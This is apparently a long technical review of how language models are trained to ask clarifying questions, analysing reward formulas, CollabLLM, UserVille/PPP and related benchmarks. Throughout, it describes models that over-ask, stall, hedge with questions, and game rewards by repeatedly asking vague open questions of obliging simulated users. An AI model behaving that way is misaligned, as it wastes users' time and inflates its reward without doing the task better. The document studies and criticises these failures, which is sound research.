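# Over-asking and stalling in language models trained to ask clarifying questions

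## Why training on whole conversations can reward too many questions

A clarifying question is a question to the user whose answer could change what a language model does or says next. In the last few years, researchers have taught models to ask such questions by scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. The model earns its reward if the user ends up with what they wanted, and asking a question early often helps. But this reward doesn't penalize taking up the user's time unless someone adds a penalty for it. Without one, a model can learn to ask when nothing is missing, to keep asking when it could already answer, or to ask because a question is safer than an answer. Whether it learns these habits depends largely on small numbers in the reward formula and on how the user in the training conversations behaves.

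### Why models guess

An underspecified request leaves out something the model needs in order to choose the right answer or action. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues call a query underspecified when the user's goal does not follow with certainty from its words. They ran an automatic classifier over 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer is hard to give without the missing facts. In one of these queries, the user asks for parking near 72nd Street without naming a city. GPT-4, the model they tested, mostly answered such queries anyway.

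In standard preference training, annotators read a conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads annotators to prefer a complete answer that assumes one interpretation over a clarifying question, which doesn't yet give the user an answer. Their training results fit this conjecture. For ambiguous queries, such as one that uses the word "football", they simulated one user per intended meaning, had each user answer the model's question, and preferred the opening reply that left the most users with the answer they expected. Models trained on these preferences scored 4 to 5% higher on F1, a measure of overlap with the expected answers, than models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences.

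Other work applies the idea to longer conversations, using a second language model to simulate the user. This simulated user usually has the details that the request left out. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the conversation runs for at most five exchanges. Two judge models, which can see the user's hidden intent, then give the whole conversation a single grade from 0 to 10, called a dialogue-level reward.

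Reinforcement learning uses the score directly. The model produces a group of conversations from the same request, and the update makes the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used in several of these studies, first subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the scores to pair better replies with worse ones, then raises the probability of the better reply in each pair.

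*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under GRPO, a turn that asks for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search, because a single number sets the credit for both. If a conversation happens to end well, the update reinforces any pointless question in it along with everything else. Over enough samples this should mostly even out, since pointless questions turn up in bad conversations too. But a steady difference in reward between asking and answering does not even out, and it is easy to calculate.

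### The break-even rule

Take a request with one hidden detail. The model's best reading of it is right with probability p. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering at once earns p on average. If the model first asks a question that settles the matter, it is certain to answer correctly, and it earns 1 minus c, where c is the price of the question. Asking pays when 1 − c is larger than p, which is the same as

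1 − p > c.

The chance of being wrong has to exceed the price of the question. Here is the average reward for a fairly unclear request and for a nearly clear one:

| Chance that the best reading is right | Answer at once | Ask, with c = 0 | Ask, with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the unclear request, asking scores higher than answering immediately, with or without the 0.05 penalty for a question. On the nearly clear request, asking scores 0.02 higher without the penalty and 0.03 lower with it. When c = 0.05, asking improves the score only if p is below 0.95. When c = 0, it improves the score whenever the model is less than completely certain what the request means, which is the case for nearly all requests in ordinary language.

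This is a simple case of the value of information, a calculation that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form to language models. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and computes the expected value of the best action available now. For each question it might ask, it considers the possible replies, finds the best action after each, and averages the values of those actions. The question's net value is the improvement over acting now, minus the penalty c for asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise commits to an action.

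The general rule includes the stakes, which the toy version fixes at 1. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal earns 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. At a stake of 10, the rule becomes 10 × (1 − p) > c. If p = 0.98, the expected gain from asking is 0.2, four times a question penalty of 0.05, so a question can be worth asking even when a request is 98% clear.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows formally that if no reply would alter the model's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions, the question's information value cannot be positive. With no penalty for asking (c = 0), that value is exactly zero, so asking never lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues guarded against such questions by breaking ties in favour of the direct answer. This has the same effect as a tiny penalty. It removes questions that help nobody, but it keeps a question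 that helps one simulated user in fifty and delays the other forty-nine.

Under GRPO, an average gain of 0.02 from asking can be enough to make a model ask more. Suppose that questions carry no penalty and that the model makes eight attempts at each request, asking in four and settling on the same reading in the four direct attempts. On 98 requests in 100, that reading is right, all eight attempts score 1, and the group gives no signal for or against asking. On the other two, the attempts that asked score 1 and the rest score 0, so the update pushes at full strength towards asking. No group pushes the other way, so the model drifts towards asking. How far it drifts will depend on the length of the training and on any penalty for straying from the starting model.

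The same arithmetic makes a small penalty for asking affect training more than its size suggests. With c = 0.05, the 98 uneventful groups now contain scores of 0.95 and 1, and dividing by that tiny spread turns the difference into a full-strength push against asking. At p = 0.7, where the break-even rule favors asking, 70 groups in a hundred would push against it just as hard as the other 30 push for it. The rule describes what the reward favors on average, but a particular algorithm can train a model to ask more or less than that.

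### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the user knows the answer, gives it truthfully and stays in the conversation. Each assumption can fail, and each failure changes the rule differently.

If the user knows the missing detail only with probability k, and otherwise answers "I don't know", the model must sometimes fall back on its best guess even after asking. The expected gain from asking is therefore multiplied by k, and asking is worthwhile only when k × (1 − p) > c. At p = 0.7 and c = 0.05, a question is still worthwhile if the user knows the detail half the time, but not if the user knows it one time in ten.

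If the user's reply is wrong with probability e and the model acts on it, asking earns 1 − e − c, and the rule becomes 1 − p > c + e. A user who errs 5% of the time therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 0.05 for asking. Likewise, if there is a chance d that the user leaves when questioned and the model scores 0, the rule is 1 − p > c + d. Real users' mistakes and departures thus act as a penalty on questions even when the designer has not set one, provided that training samples them.

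Simulated users rarely make such mistakes or leave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with people in customer-service tasks. It found that the simulated users volunteer the relevant information upfront, cooperate through the agent's errors and never express real frustration. Agents succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human users and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In the break-even rule, such simulated users correspond to k close to 1 and e and d close to 0, so with c = 0 nothing is left to discourage questions.

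Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of partner matters. They trained one assistant against a model told to role-play a user and another against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, keeping everything else the same. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the first to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the second 58% of the time. Participants judged the assistants' overall behavior, not just their questions, but the results show that training can raise an assistant's score with an obliging partner without making people prefer it.

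Training can also reward bad questions when the simulated user is too obliging. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for each question by how much the reply raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. Their simulated user revealed the next part of that goal whenever it was asked a vague question, and the model soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add. (*InfoPO* (2026), which also rewards information, calls this risk open-question reward hacking.) Deng and colleagues then used a stricter simulated user, which answers a vague question with "No, that's all" and gives details only in reply to a specific one. After training with this user, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent it was helping succeeded on 17.8% of tasks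 instead of 14.9%. The fall in questions is the firmer result, because the difference in success amounts to only a handful of the 165 test tasks.

The rule also assumes that one question is enough. Bao and colleagues broke that assumption by blanking out each sentence of the simulated user's replies with a probability of 40%, so the agent could miss part of the user's answer. One trained agent's success rate in a retail test fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. On a second set of tasks, involving bookings, a prompt that warned of incomplete replies made agents ask five times as often after a damaged turn. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. The agents were poor at recognising what was missing and flagged as absent about half of the details they had received. Extra questions from an agent that makes this mistake so often mostly burden the user.

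### Over-asking, stalling and hedging

Over-asking means asking questions whose expected benefit to the user is smaller than the effort they require. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10. The model asks the customer to confirm this, and the customer replies, "That's what I asked for." It would have been better to ask about the payment method, which was not yet settled. *LHAW* (2026), a test set of long tasks with details removed, distinguishes a few kinds of over-asking: asking for something the task already states, asking the same thing twice, and asking three or more questions for little improvement in the result. The benefit of a question is harder to measure. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this by posing decisions as optimization problems, so that a solver can compute how much each missing fact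 could change the best plan.

A model stalls when it keeps asking questions after it has enough information to commit. For example, a user wants a table for six on Saturday at seven, at a vegetarian restaurant near the station. The model asks about price, and the reply leaves one restaurant that fits. It then asks about parking, noise and whether the party would like a window, but the same restaurant remains the top choice after each answer. The price question was useful, but the later ones delayed a booking the model could already have made. With c = 0, that delay doesn't reduce the model's reward.

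A hedging question lets the model avoid giving a wrong answer. (Herlihy and colleagues use "hedge" to mean a long answer that covers many cases at once.) For example, a user asks for the boiling point of a named solvent at sea level, and the model, unsure which of two figures is right, asks what the user needs the figure for. The user says it is for a lab report. This doesn't help, because the model's uncertainty is about chemistry and the user can't resolve it. Under the simple reward above, a hedging question gains nothing, because a conversation without an answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Hedging becomes advantageous once a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

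### Ways of charging for a question

The oldest charge is a constant per turn. Task-oriented dialogue systems, the booking and ordering programs that preceded today's chatbots, usually earned a reward for success at the end and lost a little on every turn, which Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, describe as common practice. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) has such a penalty, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) spells out the assumption behind it, that a shorter dialogue is a better one. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) gives the formula with numbers:

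R = 20 × success − T,

where success is 1 or 0 and T is the number of turns, up to 25. Divided by 20, each extra turn costs 0.05 of a success. That happens to be the price in the worked example, so a question that adds one turn pays when p is below 0.95.

A fixed penalty per turn ignores what the turn contains. A message with six questions gets the same penalty as one with a single yes-or-no question, although Herlihy and colleagues, for instance, would label the single question "clarify" and anything above three "interrogate". The penalty is also the same whether the user has to say "Tuesday" or go and find an old receipt. In long dialogues, it can also make giving up early score higher than succeeding late, since success on turn 22 scores −2 and failure on turn 1 scores −1.

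Tseng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions instead of penalizing turns. The system was rewarded for each turn in which it requested a detail it had not requested before, as well as for finding the right item and answering correctly. When both the system and the simulated user were trained, success on simulated dialogues was 73.0%, against 71.6% with the end-of-dialogue reward and its turn penalty. Most new details are probably useful in a booking task, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they are, so the same formula would also reward a system for asking about every possible detail.

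Discounting shrinks the final reward with every question instead of subtracting from it. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, propose, for an agent that decides for itself when to stop,

R = q × γⁿ,

where q is the quality of the final answer, n the number of questions and γ a number between 0 and 1. They call the penalty critical, because every reply makes a correct answer likelier and without a penalty the agent "could ask clarifying questions forever". If one question settles the matter, it pays when γ is larger than p, so γ = 0.95 gives the familiar threshold and γ = 0.99 lets the question on the 98% clear request back in. More generally, at γ = 0.95 another question has to improve the expected quality by a little over 5% of its current value. That makes questions cheapest where the answer is likely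 to be poor anyway, and free where q is 0: the user who sat through eight questions and got nothing useful does not appear in the score at all.

A free allowance charges only for questions beyond a set number m:

R = q − c × max(0, n − m).

Most people tolerate a question or two, so an allowance is reasonable, but questions within it carry no penalty, and the break-even rule again favors asking whenever the model is less than certain. With m = 3 and c = 0.05, a model that asks three idle questions about a clear request loses nothing, while one that needs five good questions for a hard request loses 0.10. A fixed question budget, which forbids further questions instead of penalizing them, has the same problem below its limit. Dong and colleagues also set a maximum number of questions, but they apply the penalty c to each question within it.

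The last form grades the charge by the effort a question demands, which makes it a user-burden penalty. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, have the simulated user sort each question into one of three grades. Low effort means that the answer was in the full version of the request, which the user has and the agent lacks. Medium effort means that the user thinks about it and has to say "I don't know". High effort means that the user must go and do some work, such as reading documentation. Leaving aside a separate term for the user's personal preferences, the reward is

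R = q + 0.05 × (1 if every question was low effort, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × M − 0.5 × H,

with M and H the numbers of medium-effort and high-effort questions. A high-effort question has to be worth half a success before it pays, which seems about right for sending someone off to read a codebase. Failed runs are a weak spot, because the training formula clips each run's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group's average, and a run that has earned nothing on the task loses nothing further by asking. The larger gap is in the number of easy questions. Each is free however many came before it, and twenty of them cost no more than one.

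## CollabLLM: a conversation reward with a charge on length

A penalty on length would apply to those twenty easy questions, because each one makes the conversation longer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, includes such a penalty in the reward for its training method of the same name. The reward also includes a grade from a judge model, whose instructions favor assistants that ask questions. In a later test, the trained model asked clarifying questions far more often than before training, both when the user's question was ambiguous and when it was clear.

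### From a reply to a score

CollabLLM rewards a reply according to how the conversation turns out. The assistant (here Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model) writes several possible replies to the user's message. For each reply, the method samples three continuations of at most two more turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the three conversations, so a question can be rewarded for the better answer that follows it. On its web page about the method, Microsoft reasons that a clarifying question "might seem like a delay but often leads to better outcomes".

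Each conversation's score is

R = S + J − min(λ × T, 1).

S is success at the task. For documents, it is BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording with a target article. For code, it is whether the program passes its tests, and for math, it is whether the final answer is right. J is the judge's grade for interactivity, from 0 to 1. T is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the user reads and writes. The charge per token, λ, is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and math. Wu and colleagues chose the lower value for documents because document lengths vary a lot, and a higher λ would easily push the charge to its maximum of 1.

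The charge reaches that maximum at 10,000 tokens for documents and at 2,000 for code and math. Suppose that a short question and the user's reply add 80 tokens to a math conversation:

| Tokens so far | Charge so far | Added charge for the question and reply |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 1,960 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2,600 | 1.00 | 0 |

After 2,000 tokens, further questions are free, and the break-even rule is back at c = 0.

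Math conversations do get that long. On the test problems, the untrained model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per conversation and the trained versions between 2,370 and 2,880, not counting the user's words. Under the formula, the charge would be 1 for a typical conversation of either kind, so it would not favor the shorter ones. But during training the charge covers only the conversation so far and the next two turns, so extra tokens in early replies still raise it. This may be why the math conversations got shorter. The code conversations averaged under 1,600 tokens and the document ones under 2,500, so the limit probably mattered little there.

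Below the limit, the charge falls mainly on long answers. At λ = 0.0005, it is 0.30 for a worked solution of 600 tokens and 0.04 for the short question and its reply. A model that misreads the request and has to write the solution twice is charged 0.60, while one that asks first is charged 0.34. This is a sensible incentive to ask when the request is unclear, but when the request is clear, only the 0.04 charge discourages asking. Unlike the effort-graded charge of Sun and colleagues, this one also doesn't depend on how hard the question is to answer.

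### What the judge adds

Under the judge's instructions, an assistant gets the highest of three interactivity grades if it "asks all relevant questions", the middle grade if it asks some, and the lowest if it asks few. If these grades map evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, each step is worth 0.5, half as much as solving the problem. The word "relevant" offers some protection against over-asking, but nothing in the instructions lowers the grade of an assistant that asks too much. Their example of top-grade behavior is an assistant that restates a question about the causes of climate change and asks whether the user wants specific examples or a general overview.

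Consider a user who poses a complete math problem that the model can solve. The model answers directly in 700 tokens, and the judge gives it the middle grade:

1 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 1.15.

Now suppose that the model first asks whether the user would like to see every step, which adds 80 tokens, and that the judge gives the highest grade:

1 + 1 − 0.39 = 1.61.

The question has changed nothing about the solution, and the reward is 0.46 higher. If b is the average amount by which a question raises the judge's grade, the break-even rule becomes

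1 − p + b > c.

With c = 0.04, asking a question about a perfectly clear request increases the average reward, even after the length penalty, if it raises the grade by one step in one out of twelve conversations.

These grades are invented, but one of Wu and colleagues' examples suggests that the effect is real. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code at once and adds steps the user didn't request, while the other asks about the user's preferences. When Wu and colleagues scored both replies without simulating further turns, task success was 0 for both, because the code was wrong and the question had put off the answer. The question still scored slightly higher in total, entirely because of its brevity and the judge's grade. When they added two or three simulated turns, its lead grew much larger, because the user's answers led to a correct program.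 In this example, most of the reward for asking came from the result, and a smaller part from the act of asking.

The reward may favor asking even more when other people reproduce the method. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to training CollabLLM with the open-source library verl, lists Wu as one of its two contributors. For math, it gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and sets the length penalty at 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the value in the original paper, with no mention of a maximum. The penalty for the 80-token exchange is then 0.008, which a judge would offset by raising the grade in only one conversation out of sixty.

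The simulated user also makes questions seem useful. For the document task, Wu and colleagues instructed it to begin with vague or incomplete demands and to provide the necessary information when the assistant asks for details. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving a wrong date, but it almost always has an answer. A model trained with this user mostly practices filling in missing information, so it gets very little practice recognizing when a request is already complete.

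### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the untrained Llama, both with and without a prompt to be proactive and ask clarifying questions. They trained several versions, and for the later transfer test they used the one trained with online DPO, which takes its pairs of better and worse answers from the model's own replies.

| Task | Measure of success | Untrained | Prompted | Online DPO |
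|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code | Programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model solved 33 of the 200 math problems, eight more than the prompted model. It also wrote less than the untrained model on every task. On documents, its interactivity score rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but training rewarded interactivity, so this rise is weaker evidence than the gains in success. Wu and colleagues noticed that the prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary clarifying questions, but they don't report how often any model did so on these tasks.

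CollabLLM also varies how many future turns the reward covers, using the document task. Rewards that scored only the immediate reply did worse than rewards that included simulated turns, even when both contained the same success, length and judge terms. Longer windows generally helped, and the paper settles on two turns to balance performance against computation. The simulated turns therefore add to what the judge provides alone, which supports the idea that the model learned to ask partly because asking led to better work.

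### Asking about clear questions

The transfer test shows more directly when the model asks. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding help on Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. In one story, a child goes to the zoo with grandparents and then home for dinner. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

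| | GPT-4o | Untrained Llama | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the question is ambiguous | 15.44% | 16.26% | 52.84% |
| Answers when the question is clear | 95.60% | 90.40% | 72.32% |
| Asks when the question is clear | 4.40% | 9.60% | 27.68% |
| Macro accuracy | 55.52% | 53.33% | 62.58% |
| Macro F1 | 56.62% | 53.31% | 55.08% |

Wu and colleagues read this as a success. The model now asks in about half of the cases where it should, keeps what they call high accuracy on clear questions, and has the best macro accuracy of the three. They conclude that its collaborative habits carry over to new tasks, though they note that its F1 score could improve relative to GPT-4o. But the share of clear questions on which it needlessly asks for clarification has also nearly tripled, from about 10% to about 28%.

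The two summary scores disagree because macro F1 depends on how common ambiguous questions are and macro accuracy does not. Macro accuracy is the plain average of the first two rows, while macro F1 averages one score for asking and one for answering. Given the published rates, the three F1 scores fit a test set in which about 11% of the questions are ambiguous. With that mix, the untrained model takes the right action about 82% of the time, CollabLLM about 70% and GPT-4o about 87%. About four in five of CollabLLM's clarifying questions are about items that were already clear.

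That proportion was much the same before training, although CollabLLM asks about three times as often as the untrained model. This is somewhat to the method's credit, because only one in nine of the additional questions would have landed on an ambiguous item if they had fallen at random, and about one in five did. Training therefore mainly made the model ask more often, and taught it only a little about when to ask.

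Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a missed ambiguity. If they are equally bad, the training helps only where more than a third of the questions are ambiguous. If a needless question is a fifth as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%, and CollabLLM comes out slightly ahead even on this test. Herlihy and colleagues' classifier marked 23% of chatbot queries as critically underspecified, which is between these two thresholds. CollabLLM's reward in effect put a very low penalty on needless questions. It deducts 0.04 or less for a short exchange, and the judge's score may make up for that, so it is not surprising that the model asks for clarification on about 28% of clear questions.

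### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked with the untrained Llama, the prompted Llama or CollabLLM, without knowing which.

Users gave CollabLLM's documents an average rating of 8.50 out of 10, and 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. This gap of 17.6 percentage points is probably the source of the paper's headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction. The gap was much smaller for ratings of at least "good", 91.4% against 88.5%. The percentages fit groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error on the 17.6-point gap is around 18 points and the result could just about be chance. More users also found CollabLLM highly engaging, 63.8% compared with 42.6%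 for the untrained model.

CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster than the untrained model's users and 15.6% faster than the prompted model's, which means the prompted model's users took about 6% longer than the untrained model's. One of the prompted model's users called it "very redundant" and said it "asked me the same questions over and over", although its instructions told it not to repeat information. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that training on whole conversations produces better questions than telling a model to ask.

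CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault. One participant complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it". Such a question cannot help, because the answer is already in the conversation, yet the token charge penalizes it no more than a useful question of the same length. Another participant praised the assistant for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of", so some questions helped the user beyond the information they collected.

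The study's design favors an assistant that asks questions. Participants first had to write notes on at least six questions about their chosen topic, so they had answers ready. The instructions then told them to share these notes gradually rather than all at once, and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. Nearly every conversation therefore began with an incomplete request from a person who knew the missing details and had agreed to supply them. The study provides little evidence about clear requests like those that caused trouble in Abg-CoQA.

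Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges before they could finish the task, which paid $10. An impatient user could not leave with an early draft or give up after a third question, so d, the chance of leaving in the break-even rule, was close to 0. The minimum may also have hurt the untrained model. If it produced a decent document in its first reply, the user still had seven exchanges to fill, and ratings of the untrained model did decline between the sixth and ninth turns. An assistant that spent its first three turns on questions didn't have this problem. The time saving is real under these rules, but it can't show how long participants would have stayed by choice.

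The positive result still deserves some weight, because assistants trained with a role-playing model often fail to please real people. The simplest simulated user that Suh and colleagues tested has instructions very close to CollabLLM's, including the advice to avoid being too detailed, and people preferred the assistant trained with it only 51% of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, that assistant trailed the one trained with a more realistic simulated user, and the gap was largest in creative writing. Yet Wu and colleagues' participants, whose tasks included creative writing, preferred the trained model. The reward, the model or the eight-exchange rule may explain the difference.

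### Later tests

A later benchmark, introduced in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), measures how often models ask questions when a request is vague and when it is complete. The researchers made the vague requests by removing information from complete ones that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For instance, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points, with a focus on its economic implications, becomes "Help me work on this article". In a milder version, the details stay and only the goal becomes unclear. Untrained Llama asked a question in response to only 0.8% of the mildly vague requests and 1.2% of the fully vague ones.

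Zhang and colleagues also developed a training method that rewards each question for the missing facts it brings out and the answer it leads to, and subtracts a penalty for every turn. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way asked questions on 88.4% of mildly vague requests and 5.2% of complete ones. With only a prompt to ask, the same model asked on 38.4% of the mildly vague requests and 42.8% of the complete ones, so the prompt made it ask without helping it tell the two apart. These rates can't be compared directly with CollabLLM's 28% on clear questions in Abg-CoQA, because the test is different and the model is over three times the size and was trained on the same kind of request it was tested on. But they show that a model can ask about most vague requests without often asking about clear ones.

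Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, reuse CollabLLM's document and math tasks but learn a separate reward for each turn from the final score. After 20 training steps, the reply that cleared up an ambiguity at the start of a math tutoring example got the highest reward of any turn. Separate rewards could help keep a pointless question from sharing the credit for a good conversation, though a judge biased toward questions would still affect the final score. *CollabSciReM* (2026) trains a model with CollabLLM's recipe on scientific conversations to compare the recipe with a reward designed for science. It measures accuracy, success within five turns and tokens per response, so a needless question would affect the results only if it used up a turn or made the response longer.

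*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested CollabLLM with simulated users who do not yet know what they want. Such a user might ask for a story with a unique tone but be unable to say which tone until they see a draft that is too emotional. The score is the share of the user's hidden preferences that emerge within five turns. CollabLLM scored slightly below untrained Llama on creative writing (37.3 against 38.2), and further below it on technical writing (45.8 against 49.1) and drawing (43.0 against 45.6). Kim and colleagues attribute this to its training in clarifying questions, which these users often couldn't answer. In the break-even rule, k is low for such users because the model uses a turn on a question and then has to guess anyway. Showing the user a few options can work better, because people can recognize a preference they couldn't have described.

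Kim and colleagues also ran CollabLLM on a copy of its own document task, where the simulated user does have a target article. It scored 0.214 on BLEU, below the untrained model's 0.239, and 48 on interactivity, against the untrained model's 46. Wu and colleagues had reported an interactivity score of 92 for their best version, against 46 for the untrained model. The re-test suggests that the large gain in interactivity depends on the choice of judge model. It doesn't refute the original result, because it used 50 articles and a different judge model, and Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method. CollabLLM did improve on the untrained model on a set of factual questions, half of them ambiguous, where the simulated user could specify the intended meaning. Its F1 score was 0.197, against 0.174 for the untrained model.

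## Coding agents trained with and without a charge for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues trained the same model with and without a penalty for burdensome questions, which is the most direct way to test whether training teaches a model to over-ask. The agents worked on software and research tasks. The agent trained without the penalty asked more than four questions per task, only about half of them good, while the agent trained with it asked about one, which was nearly always good. In a later study, programmers mostly judged the number of questions favorably but also complained of generic and repeated questions, which the training reward hardly penalizes.

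### Vague tasks and a user who grades the questions

Sun and colleagues train agents with a method called PPP (productive, proactive and personalized) in an environment called UserVille. They start from tasks with complete instructions and have a language model rewrite each one to keep the intent but drop or blur the details. In the software task, the agent reads a code repository and lists the functions that need editing to fix a reported bug. In the research task, it searches a collection of documents for the answer to a hard question.

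The agent has a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and can see the complete instructions. In one example, the user vaguely reports a confusing error in an astronomy library. The agent fails several times to reproduce the error, then asks which columns of the data table are involved. The user describes the exact steps that trigger the error, and the agent writes the correct fix.

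The simulated user also grades each question as low, medium or high effort, and these grades determine the bonus of 0.05 and the penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 described earlier. A separate part of the reward depends on whether the agent follows the user's preferences. Most of the twelve preferences in training are about style, such as short questions or multiple choice, but two directly affect how many questions the agent asks. One user wants no questions, and the reward drops by a point if the agent asks any. Another expects at least three, and the reward drops by a point for each one missing, so a perfect solution after two questions earns almost no reward. The average number of questions therefore partly reflects these preferences.

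### What clipping does to the penalties

Leaving preferences aside, clipping each run's total to between 0 and 1 has this effect on some typical runs:

| Task | Questions | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | All low effort | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Solved | One medium effort | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Solved | One high effort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Failed | All low effort | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed | One medium effort | −0.10 | 0 |
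| Failed | Three high effort | −1.50 | 0 |

The penalties work as intended on solved tasks. On a failed task, the first burdensome question costs the agent the bonus of 0.05, and every later one is free. (The software task gives partial credit, so many of its runs are somewhere in between.)

Clipping the penalty changes when a high-effort question increases the agent's expected reward. Suppose a question raises the chance of solving a hard task from 10% to 40%. With the full penalty, asking earns 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 on average, and not asking earns 0.10. With clipping, the penalty applies only when the agent succeeds, so asking earns 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Ignoring the small bonus, a high-effort question must add more than 50 percentage points to the chance of success to be worth asking under the full penalty, but under the clipped penalty it only has to more than double that chance, which takes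 only a small increase on tasks the agent would probably fail anyway.

The published formula may weaken the penalties further, because it clips each run's reward but compares it with the group's unclipped average. For example, if eight attempts at the same task fail, four with only easy questions and four with one high-effort question each, their unclipped average is −0.225. The clipped rewards are 0.05 and 0 respectively. Both are above the average, so the update would reinforce all eight attempts, including those with high-effort questions. If the code clips all the rewards before averaging them, the update would instead favor easy questions and discourage high-effort ones. The formula could just be loose notation, but anyone who reuses it should check whether their code clips the rewards before averaging.

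### Results of removing the effort reward

To test the coefficients, Sun and colleagues trained the agent under three conditions: without the effort reward, with only its penalties, and with both its penalties and its bonus. Under their reward, an interaction is good if every question is low effort for the user. The last two columns can be derived from the first two.

| Effort reward | Questions per task | Good questions | Good per task | Others per task |
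|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 51% | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 93% | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties removed nearly all of the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones, which carry no penalty. The likely reason is that an agent can't be sure beforehand how the user will grade a question. When 49% of its questions are bad, the average penalty per question is about 0.05 if the bad ones are all medium effort and about 0.25 if they are all high effort, so early in training the penalties discourage asking any question. Once 93% of the questions are good, the average penalty is below 0.04, and the agent can ask more freely.

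The bonus seems to have brought back some good questions. This is a little surprising, because clipping cancels the bonus on a fully solved task, and a run with no questions arguably meets the condition that every question was low effort. The difference of 0.29 questions could also be chance variation between training runs.

During training with the effort reward, the agent's average number of questions on the software task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions increased steadily, medium-effort questions increased and then declined, and high-effort questions stayed rare. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned to ask more questions and then to ask better ones. Without the effort reward, medium-effort and high-effort questions kept increasing. The researchers describe this agent as "less focused and lazy" because it relied on the user for information it could have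 found itself.

Both agents were also trained with the preference reward, in which the user expects three questions. That can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain part of the increase in the agent without the effort reward. The ablation, which compares agents trained without parts of the reward, also includes agents without the preference reward. The effort score here is the percentage of tasks that count as low effort overall, based on the user's grades.

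| Agent | Software: task score | Software: effort score | Research: task score | Research: effort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| All three (PPP) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

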